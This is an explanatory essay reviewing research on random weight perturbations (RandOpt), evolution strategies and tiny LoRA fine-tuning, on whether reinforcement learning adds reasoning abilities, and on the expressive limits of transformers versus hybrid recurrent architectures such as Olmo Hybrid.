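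In Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, the density rose steadily with size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With m = 0, which also counts changes that make no difference, it rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Most of the changes were specialised, so one that improved performance in mathematics might reduce it in chemistry. The changes were more specialised in larger models.

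To see where the helpful changes come from, Gan and Isola used a tiny network that predicts the next point of a curve, and tested it on a straight line. Without pretraining, small random changes to the network had almost no effect on its predictions. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and steps, different changes produced different plausible continuations, some of which fitted the line. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and had nothing to gain from such changes. Variety in the training data therefore seems to matter, though Gan and Isola don't claim to know why language models behave the same way.

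Their method, RandOpt, makes N copies of the model, each with its own random change, and scores every copy on 200 training examples. It keeps the best K copies, has each of them answer any new question, and returns the most common answer. The main experiments used N = 5,000 and K = 50. RandOpt computes no gradients, and no copy depends on an earlier one, so with enough machines all the copies can be scored at once.

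The main rivals were PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. PPO judges an answer against the score a second network expected, while GRPO judges it against other answers to the same question. The third rival, evolution strategies, also changes weights at random but does so in many rounds. Every method got the same amount of training computation. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

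| Model and task | Base | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | The same, with voting | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.9 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 75.6 | 85.0 |
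| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, chemistry | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 46.3 | 43.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B base, programming | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 56.8 | 40.5 |

RandOpt matched or beat the other methods in most comparisons, but it had the advantage of a vote among 50 models, while the others normally answered once. With only one model (K = 1), it did much worse. Voting also improved the other methods, bringing PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies to around 79% on Countdown with OLMo 3 Instruct after 500 training steps. Most of the extra computation needed for voting can be avoided, since Gan and Isola trained a single 3-billion-parameter model on the ensemble's answers and it reached 84.3% on GSM8K, compared with 87.1% for the ensemble.

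Guessing fails without pretraining. On Countdown, untrained networks of every size stayed near zero accuracy with RandOpt. RandOpt also did nothing for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 0.1 billion parameters, and did little for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Accuracy began to climb quickly at around 1.5 billion parameters. The benefit shrank again in still larger models because the base model was already good.

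### What the random changes do

Some of the gains come only from better formatting. An automatic marker rejects a correct GSM8K answer if the model doesn't put it after the required symbol. RandOpt scored 86.7% on this test with the 3-billion-parameter model. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 points of this came from questions the base model had answered correctly but formatted badly, and 12.3 from questions it had got wrong. Only 0.7% of questions went from right to wrong. These figures imply that the base model scored about 56% under strict marking, far below the 79.8% in the main comparison, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how the baseline is marked. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

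Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then achieved them without changing the weights. They gave each member of the ensemble a fixed list of random bonuses and penalties, one per token. At every step, they added this list to the raw scores that determine the model's next-token probabilities. Selection and voting worked as before. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised OLMo 3 Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. RandOpt reached 80.7% with five times as many guesses. With equal budgets, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

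A random change in how likely a model is to produce each word is very unlikely to contain a method for solving equations. The frozen model must already have been able to find these solutions, and the random changes only made it try different routes. Often even the selection step was unnecessary. On Countdown, a plain vote among answers sampled at random from the unchanged OLMo model scored 92.1%, against 91.7% for RandOpt in the same set-up. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for their version of this vote, which exaggerated RandOpt's advantage. Selection did help weaker models, whose answers are too unreliable for a vote alone to work.

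Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters and don't rule out a useful structure among nearby weights. But results from other models and tasks also suggest that good guesses are less common than "thicket" implies. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) made 300 guesses per noise level on each of 18 models and found lasting improvements on GSM8K in 12 of them. They then searched for nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or following a cipher. The search found at least one behaviour in only eight models, and it failed in every model for three of the nine.

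The geometric explanation is therefore in doubt, but the case that these tasks need little further learning is stronger, because a good part of the gain requires no change to the network.

### Evolution strategies

RandOpt throws away everything it learns from bad guesses. Evolution strategies use them. In each round, the method tries N random changes ε₁, …, ε_N, and rescales their scores so that the average is zero and the spread is one. It then moves the weights a little towards the changes that did well and away from those that did badly:

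new θ = old θ + α × (1/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N)

where Z₁, …, Z_N are the rescaled scores and α sets the step size. The method needs no gradients and only one score per answer. Researchers had mostly ignored it for language models because a random search through billions of dimensions seemed hopeless. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more guesses per round on networks with only millions of parameters.

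Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made evolution strategies work with 30 guesses per round on models of up to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, the method improved seven models by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO, with the same number of example evaluations for each method. The researchers used the same evolution strategies settings for every model but tuned the reinforcement learning separately for each.

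These margins are only rough, because two papers that share an author report very different PPO scores on Countdown. Qiu and colleagues report 0.3% for the smallest Qwen model and 42.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, while *Neural Thickets* reports 14.8% and 9.9%. The two papers' scores for evolution strategies agree closely. Evolution strategies therefore look reliable on this task, but how far they beat reinforcement learning depends on how well the reinforcement learning was set up.

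Surprisingly, 30 random directions give a useful signal in a space of billions of dimensions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the changes that matter may vary along relatively few dimensions. Gan and Isola's own table contradicts the strong form of their conclusion that the choice of search method hardly matters after good pretraining. Starting from the same Llama model, PPO and GRPO achieved nothing on Countdown, while evolution strategies gained about 50 points. The learning algorithm therefore had a large effect, even if better tuning would have reduced it.

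### Thirteen numbers

If the network already has the ability, a very small adjustment might bring it out. The usual method for making small adjustments is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. Even with the thinnest possible matrices, LoRA trains about three million parameters in a model with eight billion.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces W with

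W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and describe the directions in which W acts most strongly. The matrices P₁, …, P_u are random and fixed. Only the multipliers v₁, …, v_u are trained, and many weight matrices can share them, so the entire network can have as few as one trained parameter.

Reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% by training 120. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but one of its tables gives 88.2%, which would eliminate most of the improvement. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters on difficult mathematics problems raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters (55.2%). Training 196 parameters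 achieved 87% of that gain.

The training objective mattered a lot at this scale. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions token by token, reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many incidental details, such as its wording, which the model cannot distinguish from the parts that matter. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit indicates whether the attempt succeeded, so there is less to store.

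They also suggest that so few numbers suffice because the knowledge may already be in the network, with only the style left to change, for instance towards writing longer solutions. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, which fits this explanation. But Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics.

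Gröger and colleagues found a similar result across a wider range of tasks. They trained one vector per layer and added that same vector to the layer's activations for every input. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, this "shift" raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA reached 74.5%. Since the shift is constant, the frozen network alone must distinguish one question from another.

They take this as evidence that the ability was there already. However, a shift could also teach a model ciphers and look-up tables that the researchers had invented, which cannot have been in the pretraining data, so a small update can hold new information. Their shift has about 40,000 numbers even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is enough for a short table. The 13-number result is better evidence that training mostly brought out existing knowledge, because its 26 bytes can hold very little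 new information.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same issue has divided researchers who study reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. They usually measure performance with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@k at large k shows which problems it can solve at all.

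Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it managed to solve. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least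 one solution used valid reasoning. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, raised the share of problems solved at both small and large k.

Later experiments found similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model failed before training and solved afterwards, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the benefit of short training again came from formatting, though longer training modestly improved reasoning.

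In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies the model knew. They invented an arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols and two kinds of problem. The first kind required finding the result of a series of steps, which suits working forwards, and the second required finding the unknown starting value, which suits undoing the steps. Under reinforcement learning, models that had seen only the forwards strategy levelled off at about 60%, and those that had seen only the backwards strategy at about 50%. A model that had seen both, assigned to problems at random, quickly learned which to use where and passed 95%. No model invented the strategy it lacked. But the models did get better at carrying out a known strategy on longer problems, with six to nine steps instead of the two to five in their earlier training.

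There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) trained a small model on varied tasks for much longer than usual, and reported that it solved some problems the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model partway through pretraining, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning only sharpened what it could already do. The order of training may therefore affect which result researchers see.

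Evidence is mixed on whether models can learn to combine skills they already have. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026) argues from controlled experiments that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw something similar but count it as improving a known strategy. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that needed two skills together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

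Part of this dispute is about what counts as new. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time, it completes the whole proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the proof 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but it can now complete a proof that no practical amount of sampling would have produced before. Even random typing would achieve a perfect pass@k with unlimited attempts, so the measure is informative only when k is a practical number of attempts.

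Reinforcement learning might stay close to what the model can already do because GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question. If every answer fails, the model learns nothing from that question. A curriculum that starts with easier problems could get round this, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond what its base can do. Reinforcement learning can also build abilities from scratch, since MuZero learned its games with no pretraining. For language models, short runs on familiar kinds of problem seem mostly to select among abilities the model already has. Longer or better-ordered training can add to those abilities, though how much is still an open question.

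Even the selection result doesn't show that representation is the bottleneck. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms by subtracting the share of problems each trained model solved in one attempt (pass@1) from the share the base model solved within 256 attempts (pass@256). The gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. The base model could already produce correct answers to a large share of the problems, but none of the six algorithms made it do so reliably. By the test of holding one part fixed, that is a shortcoming of the learning algorithms.

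### Where the pretrained representation came from

Gan and Isola conclude that post-training becomes easy once a model has a strong pretrained representation. "Representation" here means what training has put into the network, which an untrained network of the same design lacks despite having the same expressive power. When their control experiment kept the architecture and the random search but removed the pretraining, performance fell to nearly nothing, so the easy post-training depended on earlier learning.

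Gröger and colleagues traced how that ingredient builds up by comparing copies of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training, all with the same architecture. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a constant shift could already raise accuracy on simple text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, neither kind of adaptation did better than always giving the most common answer until about 105 billion tokens, out of 3.9 trillion in the first stage of pretraining.

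They also trained the model to write in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of them, but a shift could do so for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, a shift worked for 38 to 41. So less learning was needed at the end because gradient descent had done more of it during pretraining.

The Atari learner with hand-made features showed that a weighted sum can be enough when people supply the right features. Here gradient descent learned the features from trillions of tokens, and adjusting 13 numbers or taking a vote was then enough. The last stage of learning therefore seems to require little on tasks close to the pretraining data. These experiments don't show whether a different method could have built equally good features from far less data, or features with a better internal structure, because every successful one started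 from a network that gradient descent had already trained.

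## What a transformer can and cannot express

The experiments with random guesses and tiny adjustments kept the architecture fixed and measured how much the network had already gained from training. An architecture also has limits that no training can remove. Minsky and Papert proved such a limit on the perceptron's ability to detect connectedness. A similar result for transformers depends on an unproven assumption, and it is easy to confuse with two other theorems that seem to imply the opposite.

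### Three claims about expressive power

The first of these theorems is universal approximation, the classical result that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. For example, if a network has a single input and each hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero, the graph of its output is made of straight segments, and each unit can add one bend. Ten units can follow the curve x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025, and doubling the number of units cuts the error to a quarter. The theorem assumes that the network can be as large as necessary and that the number of inputs is fixed, so it doesn't cover a single network that must handle longer and longer inputs.

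The second is Turing completeness. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of rules, an unlimited tape, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reviews proofs that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if it may write as many intermediate tokens as it likes. The tokens record what the machine did at each step. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the head's moves to get its position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote. For example, after moves right, right and left, the head is one cell to the right of where it started, so the transformer looks up what the machine wrote there just before the second move.

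Some of these proofs assume that the transformer has unlimited precision, which no real computer has. A 2026 proof needs only precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. All of the proofs assume that the transformer can take an unlimited number of steps, computing one at a time.

The third claim is about what a transformer can compute in one pass, going straight from the input to the answer.

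| Claim | What may grow | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Universal approximation | The network, for inputs of a fixed size | Some network comes as close as desired to any continuous function |
| Turing completeness | The number of tokens written, and the precision | One fixed network can carry out any computation |
| One pass at fixed depth | The input, with precision growing slowly | The network can solve only problems in a class called TC0 |

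All three are true, because they allow different things to grow.

### Why one pass stays within TC0

Computer scientists describe parallel computation with circuits, in which bits pass through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses a single bit. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between input and output. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it for every input length n, with the same depth for every n and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

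William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in this class. The proof builds a circuit, one part at a time, that does the same calculation as the transformer.

It assumes that each number in the transformer has on the order of log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the text. With a fixed number of bits, the transformer couldn't even average over a long text, because each token's weight of 1/n would round to zero once n was large enough.

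Many operations in a layer, such as comparing one query with one key, involve only a few numbers. The input to such an operation has c·log₂ n bits for some constant c, so it can take only 2^(c·log₂ n) = n^c different values. A circuit can check all of these at once and output the stored answer for the one that matches. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) notes that this takes a depth of three and a number of gates that grows as a power of n.

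Attention must also add up values from all n tokens. AND, OR and NOT gates alone can't do this at constant depth, but majority gates can, so each transformer layer adds a constant amount of depth to the circuit. For L layers, Merrill and Sabharwal's circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L, where a is the depth of the part that adds numbers. A longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

TC0 includes nontrivial problems such as multiplication and sorting. The bound is close to exact. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors can get longer as the input does.

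### Swapping five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps them two at a time. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first and third cups gives CBADE, and then swapping the third and fifth gives CBEDA. Doing the same two swaps in the opposite order gives EBADC, so the final arrangement depends on the order of the swaps.

Tracking a light switch is easier than tracking the arrangement of five cups. If the starting position is known, whether the light is on depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and constant-depth TC0 circuits can count flips. No one knows how to find the arrangement of the cups by counting at constant depth.

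A fast parallel method, though, combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement, then combines those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, because the number of rounds grows as log₂ n. The class NC1 consists of the problems that circuits can solve at a depth proportional to log n, using gates with at most two inputs. It contains TC0.

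Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains, any other problem in NC1 can be converted into tracking rearrangements of five or more objects. This doesn't work with four or fewer, because the rearrangements can be broken down into stages in which order doesn't matter, so counting is enough.

Therefore, if a fixed-depth transformer could solve the five-cup problem at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Researchers widely believe they differ, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes that nobody has proved it. Mathematicians seem to have been far from a proof. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) points out that nobody has proved strong limits even for depth-three circuits of this kind. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta,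 it was still unknown in August 2026 whether TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of n. AI systems have since proved several famous conjectures in complexity theory, including the Unique Games Conjecture (Aaronson, *Podcast about the Topic*, 2026), so this question may also be settled soon.

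The five-cup problem is an example of state tracking, in which a system must apply a series of updates in order. Other examples are following the variables in a program and, with certain notations for the moves, the pieces in a game of chess. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve the hard versions of these problems in one pass.

### More steps, more depth and blank tokens

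The simplest way around the limit is to let the transformer write out its intermediate results. In the cup game, it can write the new arrangement after each swap. Each step is then easy because it depends only on the last arrangement and the next swap. The written tokens carry the state from one step to the next, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Together with later results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, their theorems give the following picture:

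| Tokens written for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| About log n | Still at most TC0 |
| About n | Everything a machine with finitely many states can solve, including the five cups, but nothing that needs more than about n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

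Some of these results use a simplified form of attention that averages over the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. Perhaps most surprisingly, the second row shows that a few written steps add almost nothing to what a transformer can express. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that many sequential problems may need about as many steps as the input has tokens.

Extra layers can do the job in fewer sequential steps by combining swaps in pairs. In each layer, every position fetches the rearrangement stored a certain distance back and combines it with its own. The distance doubles from one layer to the next. If a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones represents each rearrangement, combining two takes 125 bit multiplications, which fewer than 200 hidden units can do. In principle, then, a network needs about log₂ n layers of modest size to follow n swaps, and no fixed number of layers is enough for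 every n.

Another option is to add blank "padding" tokens to the input. They give the transformer more places to compute in parallel, but no more steps in sequence. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that with enough padding tokens, transformers can solve every problem in TC0. They still can't solve problems outside it, so padding doesn't help with the five cups unless TC0 and NC1 turn out to be equal.

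### A recurrent layer that can swap

A classic recurrent network tracks the cups easily, since it can keep the arrangement in its state and update it after every swap. But it trains slowly because it has to process one token at a time. Linear recurrent layers avoid this problem. They update the state by multiplying it by a matrix, so a computer can multiply the matrices for different parts of a text at the same time and then combine the results, much like combining swaps in pairs.

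Some linear recurrent layers cannot track state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that popular early versions were limited to TC0, like transformers. They also showed that a layer can compose rearrangements if its matrix depends flexibly enough on the current input.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, built on this idea. Their model comes in a 7-billion-parameter version in which three out of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention. The recurrent layer is a Gated DeltaNet. Its state is a matrix S, which it updates and reads at each token t by

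S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

where y_t is the output. As in attention, q, k and v are a query, a key and a value computed from the token. The key has length 1, I is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1. The factor α makes old contents fade. The bracket changes whatever the state holds in the direction of k, multiplying it by 1 − 2β and leaving all other directions alone. The last term stores v under the key k.

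The 2 in front of β is an addition to the original design, and it makes a large difference. Suppose the state holds two numbers, a and b. Swapping them leaves their sum unchanged but reverses the sign of their difference. With the key k = (1, −1)/√2, the update acts only on the difference. In the original version, the multiplier is 1 − β, which lies between 0 and 1. It can shrink the difference to nothing, which leaves two copies of the average, but can never reverse it. With the 2, the multiplier can go down almost to −1, and at −1 the bracket becomes

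I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which is exactly a swap. In mathematical terms, the matrix now has a negative eigenvalue, an eigenvalue being the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it doesn't turn. The same construction works for any two of five entries, so one layer can follow any number of swaps.

In exchange, the recurrent layer has a limited memory. In the 7-billion-parameter design, its state takes up about 1 megabyte however long the text is, while a standard attention layer stores about 500 megabytes for 32,000 tokens. A list of n bits has 2^n possible versions, so if the state has fewer than n bits, at least two different lists must produce the same state. When asked about a position where those lists differ, the layer gives the same answer for both, and one answer is wrong. Unlike the limit on transformers, this one doesn't depend on any conjecture.

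### State-based recall

Merrill and colleagues combined the two difficulties in a task they call state-based recall. The input is a list of bits, five variables that each hold a position in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. The task is to find the bit at the position the first variable holds after all the swaps.

For example, take the list 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, with positions numbered from 0, and let a = 3, b = 1, c = 5, d = 0 and e = 2. Swapping a with b makes a = 1, and swapping a with e makes a = 2. The answer is the bit at position 2, which is 1. Programs often change a variable and then use it to look something up in this way.

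A transformer can look up the bit but, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ, can't follow an unlimited series of swaps. A recurrent network can follow the swaps but can't store an arbitrarily long list. A hybrid can use its recurrent layers to work out the final value of a and then an attention layer to fetch the bit. Alternatively, attention can fetch the five bits first and the recurrent layers can then swap them. Merrill and colleagues prove that either arrangement can solve the task at any length, which neither kind of layer can do alone.

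They also prove a more general theorem using blank padding tokens. By Barrington's result, a simple parallel procedure can rewrite any problem in NC1 as a longer series of swaps of five objects. Attention layers can do this rewriting, using the padding tokens as space to hold the swaps, and the recurrent layers can then compose them. Hybrids with padding can therefore solve every problem in NC1, including problems with no obvious connection to swapping cups, such as working out whether a long logical formula like "(true and false) or true" is true. Transformers with padding can still solve only problems in TC0.

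If the usual conjectures hold, even this class is small compared with the set of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because an architecture that could solve all those problems in one pass could not run efficiently in parallel over long texts, so nobody could train it on trillions of tokens. Transformers train quickly because they limit sequential depth, but the hybrid result suggests that they limit it more than fast training requires.

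### Tests on small trained networks

To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and colleagues trained small networks with four layers on short pieces of code. The transformer used attention throughout, the recurrent network used only Gated DeltaNet layers, and the hybrid had three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. They also trained the recurrent network and the hybrid without negative eigenvalues. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, each measured on 256 new examples:

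| Task and size | Transformer | Recurrent | Recurrent, no negative eigenvalues | Hybrid | Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 4 updates | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking, 16 updates | 17 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking, 128 updates | 23 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 36 |
| Recall, 128 bits | 96 | 68 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| State-based recall, 16 swaps and bits | 74 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 94 |
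| State-based recall, 128 swaps and bits | 54 | 64 | 57 | 100 | 57 |

Guessing would score about 20% on state tracking, where the answer is one of five values, and 50% on the other two tasks. The results at the largest sizes match the theory's predictions. The hybrid with negative eigenvalues was right every time, even though the training examples for the two tasks with updates had at most 64 updates. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid did little better than guessing on state-based recall.

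But the TC0 limit can't explain the transformer's failure on short sequences. Two rounds of combining in pairs are enough for four updates, so a four-layer network should be able to represent a solution, yet the transformer got only about half of the four-update sequences right. This may be partly because training started at eight updates. The choice of which run to report may also have contributed. The researchers tried ten combinations of training settings for state tracking and kept the run that did best at 128 updates. The best transformer scored 23% there, close to guessing, so the choice between transformer runs was more or less random, and another run might have done better on short sequences.

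The hybrid's perfect scores are also the best of several runs. State-based recall was sensitive to the random starting point, and every architecture failed at the highest learning rate in the initial trials. The perfect scores are good evidence that training can find the hybrid's solution, but not that it does so reliably. The transformer's low scores are weaker evidence about expressive power, because they may reflect limits on what the network can represent, a failure of training to find a solution, or both.

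### What the limits mean for general intelligence

The TC0 theorem is about a fixed network that must get every case right as inputs grow without limit, but any real input has a finite length. Combining swaps in pairs takes seven rounds for 128 swaps and thirty for a billion, so a network with a few dozen layers could in principle follow any cup game of up to a billion swaps. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary tasks contain long chains of updates that are as hard to compress as swaps of five objects.

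A model that can write out its steps isn't confined to one pass. People also lose track of the cups after a while, and they manage long calculations by writing things down. A language model with access to a computer can write a short program that performs the swaps and then read the result. Aaronson reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, each of which took about three hours of heavy computation on average. That system was clearly not limited to what its model can compute in one pass.

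However, writing out a thousand updates takes a thousand sequential steps, whereas combining them in pairs takes ten rounds. Mistakes also add up, as in the example of the 20-step proof. Even at 99.9% accuracy per update, a model that never corrects itself gets all thousand updates right only 37% of the time.

Uncertainty makes the problem harder for recurrent layers too. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a linear recurrent network can track known rearrangements of n objects with a state of only n − 1 numbers. If the rearrangements are uncertain, keeping the exact probability of every possible order takes n! numbers, which is 120 for five objects and more than 3.6 million for ten. An agent in the real world usually faces this uncertainty and has to approximate.

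These results make it hard to argue that expressive power is the main bottleneck for a system that can write as much as it needs. With enough written steps, a transformer can represent a solution to any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. It still has to learn which steps to write, and Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems on chain of thought don't cover learning.

The limit on a single pass may matter more during pretraining, when the model has to predict each token of an existing text without first writing any steps of its own. Patterns that depend on long state tracking could then be out of its reach. Merrill and colleagues' full-size hybrid needed less text than a similar transformer to reach the same performance, but it is less clear that its ability to track swapped cups was the reason.

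## Whether greater expressive power makes language models learn faster

Merrill and colleagues designed their hybrid on the principle that an architecture should be able to express as many problems as possible, provided that it still trains well at scale. They think designers should rely on the optimiser to find the right function in the larger space. Classical theory gives a reason to doubt this, since a larger family of functions normally increases the estimation error. To measure how much the extra expressive power helps on ordinary text, they trained a full-size hybrid and compared it with a very similar transformer.

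### Two models with seven billion parameters

The transformer is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In three quarters of its layers, attention reaches back only 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps the layers that attend to the whole text. The new layers need more parameters, so the researchers made the hybrid slightly narrower. It has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with the transformer's 6.8 billion. In a trial run, the hybrid processed text slightly faster than the transformer, so needing fewer tokens means it also needs less computation.

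Both models trained on about six trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 49% fewer. On six other benchmarks, it matched the transformer with 19% to 58% fewer tokens.

The final scores are more mixed. Mid-training, in the table below, is a shorter stage after pretraining that uses more carefully selected text.

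| Test | Transformer, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Transformer, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions, free answer | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| LBPP, a separate programming test | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |

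The hybrid's lower programming scores after pretraining fit poorly with an explanation based on state tracking, because following the variables in a program is the standard example of state tracking. The hybrid caught up during mid-training, but that stage also used more heavily filtered data and twice the batch size, so the architecture may not account for all of the improvement.

The pretraining recipes also differed slightly. The hybrid had a newer data mixture and a different schedule for reducing the learning rate, although an early trial with the old mixture showed similar trends. On a test of finding information in long texts, the hybrid scored higher at 64,000 tokens when both models used the same method to extend their range (76.9 against 70.9), but lower at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8).

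The advantage also carried over only partly to post-training. After preliminary post-training, the hybrid was 4.5 points ahead on MMLU but scored only 10.1% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 23.5% for the transformer. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the post-training data suited the older model better, and they also had trouble with software that was not yet reliable for recurrent layers.

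### A formula for the loss

To remove the differences in recipe, the researchers trained smaller models with the same data and optimiser. They used seven sizes, from about 60 million to one billion parameters, and measured each at five points between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter. They then fitted a standard scaling law to the 35 results for each architecture:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

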